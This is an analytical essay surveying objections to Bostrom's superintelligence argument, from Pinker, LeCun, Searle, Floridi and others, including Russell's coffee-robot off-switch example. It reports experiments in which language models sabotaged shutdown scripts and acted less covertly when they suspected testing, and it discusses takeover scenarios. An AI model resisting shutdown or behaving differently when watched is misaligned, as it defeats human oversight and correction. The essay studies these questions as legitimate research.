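Wilks made the complaint more precise by looking at Bostrom's equation for the growth of machine intelligence:

dI/dt = O/R

The left side is the rate at which intelligence increases. O is "optimisation power", the skilled effort put into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom thinks these two factors decide the speed of a takeoff. Wilks called the equation decorative and thought it might have come from Ohm's law, which says that current equals voltage divided by resistance. An engineer can test Ohm's law by measuring all three quantities, but Bostrom's equation cannot be tested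 in this way until somebody says how to measure its terms.

This is a fair criticism, but people can try rough measures. Brundage reports that Grace used funding for a technology as a stand-in for effort and looked at whether more funding had led to faster progress. She found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link. Her result counts slightly against Bostrom, so evidence can bear on his claim.

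Geist also thought the history of AI was evidence against the claim, and he wrote that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, which could in principle solve any fully specified symbolic problem. It was bad at practical problems because most of them are not fully specified. Later researchers concluded that a program's power came from its knowledge rather than its method of inference, and Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its reasoning.

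Geist's other main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules for discovering new rules. It won a national war-game tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules to stop it. But most of its original ideas were stupid, and Lenat, who had to weed them out, claimed 60 per cent of the credit. Lenat eventually limited its ability to modify itself because it kept damaging its own control structure. Geist concluded that a machine that keeps inventing new concepts risks changing what its goals mean. He expected these goals to mutate, probably towards something like survival and reproduction.

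Geist and Sofge cannot both be right, because a claim that history refutes can be tested. Some of Geist's evidence is also out of date. In 2015 he wrote that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much intelligence. A more recent article about Russell in the magazine Air Mail remarks that people no longer seem able to tell when they are dealing with a machine. Geist's point about changing goals holds up better, but it weakens Bostrom's remedy more than his warning. If a machine's goals drift, giving it good values at the start may not help, and a machine whose goals have drifted towards survival would still be a concern.

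How much evidence Bostrom needs depends on what he is trying to show. He used "null hypothesis" for the view that people can safely ignore the risks of future AI for now. Brundage thought the book had demolished that view. He also said it hardly settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and that settling this might take an account of intelligence the field did not have. Geist's demand is reasonable if someone claims that disaster is coming, but showing that somebody should study the question takes much less evidence.

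### What experiments can now reach

When Bostrom wrote, no machine was general enough to test his claims about goals, but researchers now have such machines. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave AI models simple tasks on a computer that would shut down before the models had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour. However, the rate changed a good deal with the wording of the instructions, so the result does not show a fixed drive.

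The treacherous turn had looked especially hard to test because the machine would behave well whenever anyone examined it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and took fewer covert actions when they believed this. Researchers can therefore approach the problem by varying what a model believes about being watched and checking whether its conduct changes. This works only if they can tell what the model believes, and a change in conduct does not prove that the model has a long-term plan.

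Part of the intelligence explosion can also be measured. Researchers can record how much of AI research is automated, and whether progress speeds up as that share rises. They cannot yet observe a machine far more capable than people, so claims about how it would behave, whether it could take over the world, and whether humanity would get only one chance to control it still rest on extrapolation.

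The policy scholar Milton Mueller renewed the charge in 2025. According to AcademicJobs' *Powerful AI Poses No Existential Threat*, he calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, an unscientific construct, and accuses those who fear it of imagining a machine with unlimited generality and power. His criticism has some force against the claims about world takeover, but much less against the shutdown experiments, which do not depend on any definition of general intelligence.

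Science fiction may also have affected the experiments. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. A model may sabotage its own shutdown because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, or because it is imitating fictional computers such as HAL. Only the first explanation supports instrumental convergence, but the sabotage is a problem in both cases.

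## The charge that the books give machines human motives

The computers in *2001* and *The Terminator* want what a threatened person might want, which is to stay alive and to win. Several critics thought that those who warned of superintelligence had given their imagined machines the same motives without noticing. Their argument comes from biology and has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People want to survive and to dominate others because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted these things.
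2. Intelligence helps its owner reach goals but does not supply any.
3. Machines did not evolve, and engineers have no reason to build such wants into them.
4. So even a very intelligent machine would not want to survive or dominate.

### The case from evolution

The best-known phrasing of the objection is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that the gloomy forecasts "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", which Russell quotes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. He argued that people combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals because both evolved in the same competitive process. A designed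 mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an American comic strip, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then directing AI research at Facebook, often said that machines would have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people built these emotions in. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

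The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that machines would have wants of any kind for a very long time, and he expected a machine capable of deliberate evil to take centuries. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he wrote that a malevolent machine would need intentions and an understanding of human goals, and that deep learning supplied neither. His example was the Roomba, a floor-cleaning robot made by his former company, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot. It finds its way around moved furniture and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects grit in the airflow, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist.

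MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on the machine being malicious. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, picked moves that led to winning positions without any wish to humiliate him. Bostrom imagines a machine that does the same with objects in the world, and anyone in its way would care which outcomes it favoured and how good it was at producing them. Searle's complaint that such a machine would have no real motives concerns consciousness, which is a separate question. Pinker had also found it telling that technologists never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no urge to dominate. MIRI answered that human personalities of either sex are a poor guide. An invasive species can wipe out its competitors without hating them, because it is good at taking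 limited resources.

Bostrom's defenders made the charge of anthropomorphism themselves. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser rejected the idea of a machine that wakes up and turns malicious, because it makes AI too much like a person. He feared that a machine would cause human extinction as a side effect of using every available resource for its task.

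### How a goal can produce a reason to survive

Pinker and Bostrom agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom could accept the first two premises of the argument from evolution. But its conclusion does not follow, because a machine could arrive at a reason to survive by planning, even if neither evolution nor its designers gave it one. As MIRI put it, final goals may vary independently of intelligence while the intermediate goals that serve them remain much the same.

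Russell's usual example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a person will switch it off before it gets back, and that it can press a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 95 to 100 per cent, and since nothing else affects its reward, pressing it is the better plan.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of a shutdown that the button would prevent, and let *c* be the amount by which pressing it lowers the robot's chance of success. Even without fear, hatred or a survival instinct, the robot does better to press whenever *p* is greater than *c*. In Russell's version *c* is zero, so any chance of a shutdown is enough.

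The calculation assumes several things that a real machine may lack. The robot needs a goal that persists while it works, and it has to compare possible futures instead of reacting to what is in front of it. It also has to know that the switch exists, that someone may use it, and that it can act to prevent this. A Roomba knows nothing about people, so the argument is no reason to fear one.

The robot must also lack any other goal that outweighs fetching the coffee. If its designers add a large penalty for harming people, *c* rises above *p* and the robot leaves the button alone. Russell's own remedy is to make the robot unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to accept the shutdown.

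The example also shows only that the robot has a reason to stop one person from using one off switch. Showing that it has a reason to seize the world would require further premises about what the machine can do and what it would risk or give up in a takeover. Russell therefore went too far when he wrote that a machine will acquire such drives, in the extreme case even a drive to take over the world, as subgoals of any objective. Instrumental convergence needs the conditions that Bostrom attached to it, as the coffee robot example shows.

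### LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio in 2019

LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, and Russell replied with the example of the coffee robot. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a silly goal and no safeguards. He argued that engineers do not build cars without brakes, and that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. If a goal turned out badly, people could edit it directly, which would be easier than reforming a person. As a last resort, they could build a second machine solely to defeat the first, and LeCun thought the second machine, being specialized, would always win.

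Zador questioned whether disabling the person was the robot's best plan. People might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves, so pressing the button has drawbacks. A robot too powerful to be harmed by retaliation could protect its switch with a force field and leave people unharmed. Russell replied that he had defined the problem so that pressing was best, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador was right that the drawbacks matter. They reduce the number of situations in which a machine would have reason to attack anyone, but they offer less protection against a machine strong enough to bear them.

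During the argument, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why. The company had evidently given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which was the mistake LeCun had said only stupid people would make. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad effects after they appeared.

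Both men were right about Facebook. They disagreed about whether people could still make such corrections to a far more capable machine, which LeCun suggested might be the real difference between them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such a machine would have a reason to protect its goal from changes, so LeCun's ability to edit the objective is a safeguard only if the machine doesn't prevent him from using it.

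Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to summarise the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1 per cent put everyone's existence at risk. He added that mistakes had stayed limited and local while the agents making them were weak, but that more powerful agents would do more damage and leave less time to react.

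LeCun also argued that intermediate goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek to dominate. The coffee example partly supports him. An intermediate goal matters only as much as it improves the chance of success, whereas an instinct can operate even when it is useless. But this means that the robot's reason to survive varies in strength, and it is strong if a shutdown is nearly certain. Orangutans show that an intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, which Russell had never denied.

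LeCun's most useful point was that engineers train a system in advance to do well on an objective, and the system then carries out what it has learned without using the objective. Russell calculated the best plan for a certain reward, but a trained system may not follow that plan. It may have learned habits that happen to score well, which might include ignoring or avoiding an off switch. Russell's calculation can't show which habits it has learned, so somebody has to test the system.

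### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker responded to the coffee argument in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He called it fallacious to think that every intelligent system must work to preserve itself. His examples were his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony and not itself.

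The iPhone makes no plans, so it is not an exception to anything Russell claimed. The bee is a better example, because it shows that a creature can sacrifice itself when this serves its goal, and a machine might do the same. But instrumental convergence allows for that, since it says a machine would have reason to survive only as a means to its goal. A machine that could achieve its goal by destroying itself would have a reason to do so. Pinker refuted the claim that all intelligent systems preserve themselves at any cost, but he did not refute the claim that most goals are easier to achieve if one continues to exist.

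Pinker also objected that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal, whereas even a car has a steering wheel and brakes as well as an engine. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Once designers have weighed a thousand goals against each other, the machine has one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave something out. For example, nobody would think to list the colour of the sky among the things people value, but many would be upset if a machine turned it orange.

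Russell had made the general point more formally in an earlier comment, which MIRI quotes. If an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because changing them helps it do better on the *k*. This is a second way a machine can do harm without any human motive, and it applies even if the machine never thinks about its own survival.

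When Pinker complained of a supposed will to power, Russell said that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed in one. This is true of Bostrom and Russell himself, but others did write in such terms. In MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a selection of short essays by computer scientists, the computer designer Daniel Hillis predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power". In the same collection, Joscha Bach agreed with Pinker that human desires for power and self-preservation come from primate evolution. He expected machines to start out with the motives of the companies, governments and individuals that used them.

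### Whether technologists were describing their own companies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that the motives in warnings about superintelligence came from technology companies. He discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang compared it to a start-up, which he said also pursues growth single-mindedly, ignores the damage and tries to eliminate its competitors. He argued that billionaires had made "a devil in their own image", imagining that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves.

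Scott Alexander answered him in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on Slate Star Codex. He argued that if companies and superintelligent machines resemble each other because both pursue a narrow goal, that is no reason to think the machines are impossible. People also call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, he wrote, but no astronomer took that as evidence about black holes. Alexander also disputed the history, saying that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

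Russell used the same resemblance to support the warning. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he borrowed an idea from Hillis and described the fossil-fuel industry as a kind of superintelligent system that had pursued profit and outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The example shows that an organisation can pursue a goal against the wishes of many of the people it affects, but it is weaker evidence about machines because the people in a company already have human motives.

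One of Chiang's arguments does not depend on anyone's psychology. He said the idea of superintelligence was so vague that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems nobody can understand. Alexander did not answer this in his essay. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, since even a machine that only wanted to prove theorems might want more computers to do it.

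### The machine that wanted to prove a theorem

Bostrom had used almost the same example in *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. To do so, it turns the solar system, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*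 (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. There is no version that people can read, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages.

The proof shows that a machine can help solve a problem this hard without any drive to gather resources, although Bostrom's story might lead a reader to think that the ability and the drive must come together. Chiang's harmless mathematician, whose work nobody can follow, is closer to what happened.

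But the event hardly tests Bostrom's prediction, which concerned a machine that has no goal except resolving the Riemann hypothesis, makes its own long-term plans and is powerful enough to carry them out. Claude worked with a mathematician who steered the search. Bostrom's machine would also have had a reason to continue after 21 November. The mathematicians were satisfied once several programs had confirmed the proof, but a machine with no other goal could keep checking it, as the paperclip maximiser keeps recounting its paperclips.

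### Self-preservation in recent tests

Pinker noted in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Schlatter and colleagues have since recreated the coffee example on a small scale in their shutdown experiments, giving models a task that took a few steps of planning and an off switch they could find. The sabotage they recorded counts against LeCun's claim that self-preserving behaviour will not appear unless people build it in. It does not show a drive to dominate, since the models only interfered with one shutdown during a test.

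Language models also complicate the premise about evolution. They did not evolve, but they may have picked up human motives, or a habit of imitating them, from human writing. If so, expecting human-like behaviour from them is less of a mistake than Pinker supposed, though for a reason unrelated to instrumental convergence.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warned against reading too much into such tests. They saw similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and in attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. This criticism applies more to explanations of a model's behaviour than to the behaviour itself. Anyone can check whether a model disabled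 a shutdown script, but a model that writes that it wants to survive may only be repeating its training text.

Testing models with and without unfinished tasks could help separate the explanations. If a model resists shutdown only when its task is unfinished, the task is probably the reason, as instrumental convergence predicts. If it resists just as often when it has nothing left to do, it is more likely following a learned habit. The wording effect that Schlatter and colleagues found fits either explanation, since particular words might trigger a habit or change what the models took their task to be.

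LeCun still thinks the solution is to design machines properly. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep-learning pioneer, had proposed that AI should have something like a mother's instinct to protect people. LeCun responded in August 2025 that engineers should hardwire AI systems to act only on the objectives people give them, within guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans. He compared these guardrails to the instincts of animals. His proposal depends on engineers knowing how to build such safeguards, just as his 2019 argument relied on engineers not to leave them out.

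## The objection that computers have no consciousness or intentions

Pinker and LeCun argued that a machine would have no drive to dominate. The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer would have no drives, beliefs or intelligence at all. Searle taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and had for decades disputed claims that AI is intelligent. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, published in the 9 October 2014 issue of the New York Review of Books, he reviewed *Superintelligence* together with *The 4th Revolution*, a book about information technology by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. He concluded that superintelligent computers rising up by themselves to kill people were "not a real danger".

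### The Chinese room

Searle built on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge set of English instructions for handling Chinese characters. Someone outside passes him written remarks in Chinese. He follows the instructions, identifying the characters only by their shapes, and passes other characters back. The person outside takes these for the replies of a fluent speaker, though the man still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle held that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, because it handles symbols by their form (syntax) without grasping what they mean (semantics).

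According to Searle, the computer lacks intentionality, the property that makes a mental state about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his target as functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in neurons or transistors. If functionalism is true, a machine has a belief if something in it plays the causal role of a belief. Many philosophers replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese.

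Searle claimed only that running a program is not enough by itself to guarantee a mind, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. In an earlier exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith, he denied having shown that computers can't be conscious or that only neurons can produce a mind. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allowed that somebody might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or even vacuum tubes.

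### Facts that depend on an observer

In the review, Searle relied more on a different argument. He distinguished observer-independent facts, such as those about mountains and molecules, from observer-relative ones, which hold only because people treat things in a certain way. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and a chemist could not discover that by analysing the paper.

Searle argued that a computer's calculations, like money, depend on how people treat them. A person adding 2 and 2 does so in their own mind, whatever anyone else thinks, but a pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes that people interpret as addition. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post that reproduces much of the review, includes his verdict that the calculator has "no psychological reality at all".

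Preston explains the reasoning behind this. Computation is defined by syntax, and nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol, so both syntax and computation depend on an observer. What a belief is about does not depend on an observer, so computation alone can't produce a belief. This argument goes further than the Chinese room, in which Searle granted that the machine handles symbols but denied that it understands them. He later denied that it has any symbols except the ones people see in it.

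His case against Bostrom then runs as follows:

1. A computer's computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets it.
2. Real intelligence and real motives do not depend on an observer, and they require consciousness.
3. So a computer has no intelligence or motives of its own.
4. A malicious superintelligence would be a danger only if its malicious motive were real.
5. So superintelligent computers rising up against people by themselves are no real danger.

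The philosopher McGinn (2014) praised the piece in a letter to the Review and agreed that much contemporary talk about information confuses the observer-relative kind with the observer-independent kind.

### Whether a computer can have a mind of its own

Floridi attacked the distinction itself in a letter to the Review, arguing that many facts depend on the relation between the world and the observer rather than on either alone. He gave the example of food. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, yet sand is never food. Searle did not address this example in his printed reply.

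The same could be true of a chess computer. People decided to call certain electrical states chess moves, but reading the states that way lets them predict what the machine will do next, which reading them as a weather forecast would not. Even if the interpretation comes from people, something in the machine determines whether it works.

Searle's step from observer-relative computation to the absence of a mind is also weaker than he made it look. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had answered Searle's review. One commenter pointed out that Searle supports the step by comparing a person with a laptop's spell-checker. The comparison shows that a spell-checker has no psychology, which few people doubted, but it does not show that every computational system must lack one.

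Searle compared building an artificial brain to building an artificial heart. Computer models helped engineers design artificial hearts, but a model cannot pump blood as an artificial heart does. Similarly, he argued, engineers making an artificial brain would have to duplicate the brain's power to produce consciousness, perhaps in a quite different material, and a program that simulated the brain would not do this.

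Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication, questioned the analogy in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He asked whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. An artificial heart duplicates only one of the heart's powers, which engineers chose because patients need it. The powers a machine must duplicate therefore depend on the question being asked. Consciousness matters to whether a machine has experiences, but Bostrom was asking about the power to make plans and carry them out. Simulating that power can have real effects in a way that simulating a storm cannot make anyone wet, since a real opponent has to answer a simulated chess player's moves.

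Much of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Searle used it for something only a conscious being can have, while Bostrom used it for skill at prediction and planning. A computer could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense but not in Searle's. New Savanna's blogger called Searle's argument a semantic quibble, and imagined a machine joining the dispute and insisting that it was not intelligent.

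Searle's argument would be stronger if a machine needed consciousness to be capable. He came close to claiming this when he wrote that nobody can literally play chess, or do much else that is cognitive, without consciousness. Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's reply to the review, admitted that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that advanced planning requires it. But Searle could not rely on this point because, as Häggström notes in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he had accepted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce all the outward behavior a human brain produces.

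Häggström also points out that the best chess programs play far better than the strongest grandmasters. Either they do this without consciousness, in which case planning of that kind does not require it, or they are conscious, in which case Searle's reassurance does not apply to them.

### Whether a danger needs a real motive

Searle granted that behaviour is often all that matters. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, he wrote, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he made an exception for malice, because he thought that it could threaten people only if it was real, and that it could not be real without consciousness.

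Searle found it easy to imagine robots that a person has programmed to kill every human they recognise. By his account, those robots would have no motives. He therefore accepted that a machine without motives can kill people, and denied only that it could set out to do so on its own.

The computer scientist Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, thought Searle had the matter backwards, because the danger of AI comes from its behaviour. Hibbard quoted Searle's advice that anyone making an artificial brain should attend to the inner processes, since without the right ones "the behavior that results is irrelevant". This advice is reasonable for someone who wants to create a mind, but it doesn't help people who have to live with the machine. Hibbard observed that Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, though nobody supposed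 the cars were conscious. He thought computers that ran the whole world economy and kept everyone company would be very dangerous.

Searle was right that a machine may have no real goals, but he treated this as if it meant the machine would not act as though it had them. An autopilot has no wish to crash, but if its altimeter reads a thousand feet too high, it will fly the plane a thousand feet below the set altitude, even if there is a hillside in the way, and it will correct for any gust that might have lifted the plane clear. A virus has no wishes either, and it kills people whether or not anyone interprets what it does. But people have an advantage over a virus because they can plan, whereas a virus doesn't work out how to evade a vaccine; some variants happen to escape it and spread.

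Searle denied that Deep Blue had played chess at all, because Kasparov was conscious of things like a knight threatening his queen and the computer was conscious of nothing. But a chess program can calculate what its opponent might do and choose a reply, so Deep Blue could take Kasparov's queen without being conscious. Bensinger imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue. That person would hardly care whether Deep Blue met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

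Searle's own distinction supports this reply. He said that the electronic changes in a computer are observer-independent and that only their description as computation depends on people. Those electronic changes move the plane's rudder. Observer-relative things can also do damage. In 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes, even though both the calculations and the money were observer-relative by Searle's account.

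The remaining claim is that a computer could not turn on people unless someone told it to. Häggström answered it while accepting the Chinese room for the sake of argument. He called a machine's imitation of a desire a "z-desire", after the philosophers' zombie, an imagined creature that behaves like a person but has no experiences. A chess program plays many fast games against versions of itself and adjusts how it values positions according to what wins. It may come to favour doubling its rooks on a particular file, though no programmer told it to. Searle would have to call this a z-desire, but the program still moves its rooks there. Häggström saw no reason why a paperclip maximiser could not form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way.

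Häggström's example shows that a program can form an intermediate aim, such as placing rooks, that nobody gave it. But to form the aim of wiping out humanity, a machine would need a model of the whole world, which a chess program does not have. Whether engineers would build such a machine and whether it would have reason to attack anyone depend on Bostrom's other premises, which Searle's argument does not address.

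Bostrom had anticipated the objection. Bensinger points out that the book's definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a note, Bostrom added that a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality, contrary to Searle's view, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage. The discussion that Forumite started cites a similar point made before the book appeared by David Chalmers, a philosopher who takes consciousness seriously. He held that a system with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

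In *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen defended Searle against an attempted refutation by the logician Selmer Bringsjord. Pietarinen argued that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute information of consequence apart from observations of its output. If this means that a person has to read the output, the argument does not help Searle against Bostrom, because a computer connected to a motor or a bank account has consequences even when nobody reads its output.

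### Searle's question about language models

By the time Searle died in September 2025, people all over the world were having conversations with language models that resemble the exchange in the Chinese room. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) used his ideas about intentionality to distinguish what these systems do from human thought. Others disagree with him about machine consciousness. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* reports that Chalmers thinks conscious machines may soon be possible, and that Geoffrey Hinton believes they already exist.

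Interpreting the shutdown experiments doesn't require settling this question. When Schlatter and colleagues' models disabled a script that would have switched them off, the script failed to run, whether the models had desires or only z-desires. Bostrom's argument depends more on whether such a z-desire is stable enough to predict what the model would do in a new situation. The models' sensitivity to wording suggests that it was not very stable. This is a better reason for comfort than Searle's, but it depends on how particular models behave, and later models may behave differently.

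### A machine with mistaken beliefs

Paul Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2015. In the review, *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, he did not ask whether a machine could really believe or want anything. He accepted that a machine could cause human extinction without malevolence, and judged that Bostrom had successfully defended his main thesis, that there are credible reasons to think AI a significant risk to humanity's future. He thought Bostrom had underestimated one difficulty, concerning how the machine would form its beliefs.

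Bostrom assumes that a rational agent starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it as evidence comes in. Mathematical results show that agents with moderately different starting probabilities reach the same conclusions if they receive enough evidence of enough kinds. Bostrom inferred that giving a machine sound standards of belief might be easier than giving it good goals. Thorn replied that the results assume the agent knows what counts as evidence. Someone has to specify when the machine should accept a statement as evident and revise its other beliefs to fit, and philosophers have no agreed account of this.

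A machine with excellent goals could therefore still cause a disaster if it had false beliefs about the world. Its designers could not easily leave this problem to the machine. Bostrom had suggested letting a superintelligence work out what people would value on reflection, but Thorn noted that it would need sound standards of evidence before anyone could trust its answer. Hibbard worried about a related failure, in which a machine deceives itself about its own observations. "Belief" in these arguments need only mean a state that guides what the machine does, as the autopilot's altitude reading does, so Searle could accept all of them by putting a "z" in front of the word.

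### Floridi against believers and deniers

Floridi agreed with Searle that computers cannot think, which is partly why the review annoyed him. In his letter he called it "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He argued that Turing had removed people from the centre of the world of information, just as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had removed them from other central positions. People now shared that world with devices that outperformed them at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He wrote that the pressing question was what they could achieve in an environment that people kept adapting to suit the devices.

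Searle replied that the first three revolutions concerned things that exist regardless of observers, such as the solar system, whereas information depends on conscious minds. He also quoted Floridi's claim that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". Floridi had said in the letter that only our way of conceiving the world is informational. Searle thought this trivial, since every conception of the world contains information about it. His complaint about Floridi's metaphysics was fair, but neither man discussed in the exchange whether Bostrom's machine would be dangerous.

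In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, an article of spring 2015, Floridi described the debate as one between two churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that the present generation's first duty is to prevent this or make it benign. AItheists, among whom he named Searle, believe that computers only shuffle symbols and that there is therefore nothing to discuss. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a reworked version published in the magazine Aeon in May 2016, he compared the future of AI to a dark room that people imagine to be full of monsters, when they could turn on the light and avoid the furniture. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating Nazi slogans on Twitter and lasted sixteen hours. He thought it had worked no better than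 kitchen paper, because it absorbed whatever people said to it.

In both pieces he held that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible". He argued that a person who already feels unwell has reason to plan for being ill tomorrow, but not for the possibility of being a butterfly dreaming of being human. He granted that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that they would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. He considered superintelligence a similarly implausible possibility because nobody knew how to begin building one, since nobody understood how the brain produces intelligence.

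Aircraft engineers did not need to understand in detail how birds fly, so this is weak support for "utterly". Floridi's account of why machines succeed is a better argument. A dishwasher cleans plates well because engineers built a box in which cleaning plates requires no understanding. He argued that people have "enveloped" much of the world in data and devices in the same way, so that machines can land an aircraft or find the cheapest fridge using memory and calculation. If machines succeed only inside such envelopes, they might be harmless outside them. Computer-checked proofs fit this account quite well, since a language such as Lean is an environment in which a program can check every step.

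But Floridi also wrote that the digital revolution had left no part of life untouched and had redefined conflict, crime, security and political power. A machine confined to the envelope could therefore still affect a great deal. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, went further and wrote that agency had "irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence", meaning that machines now act successfully without being intelligent. He offered this as a reason not to believe in superintelligence, but Bostrom's argument requires only that machines act successfully. If Floridi is right, there is less reason to think that a lack of understanding will hold machines back.

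### Where consciousness does matter

Part of Searle's case is sound. If a machine has no motives of its own, nobody can sensibly blame it, and the people who built or deployed it remain responsible for what it does. O'Gorman thought people were already in danger of forgetting this, because they habitually treat computers as agents with beliefs and desires. Häggström's chess program complicates the matter, since its makers did not foresee how it would play. They could still be responsible for releasing something whose behaviour they could not predict, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite.

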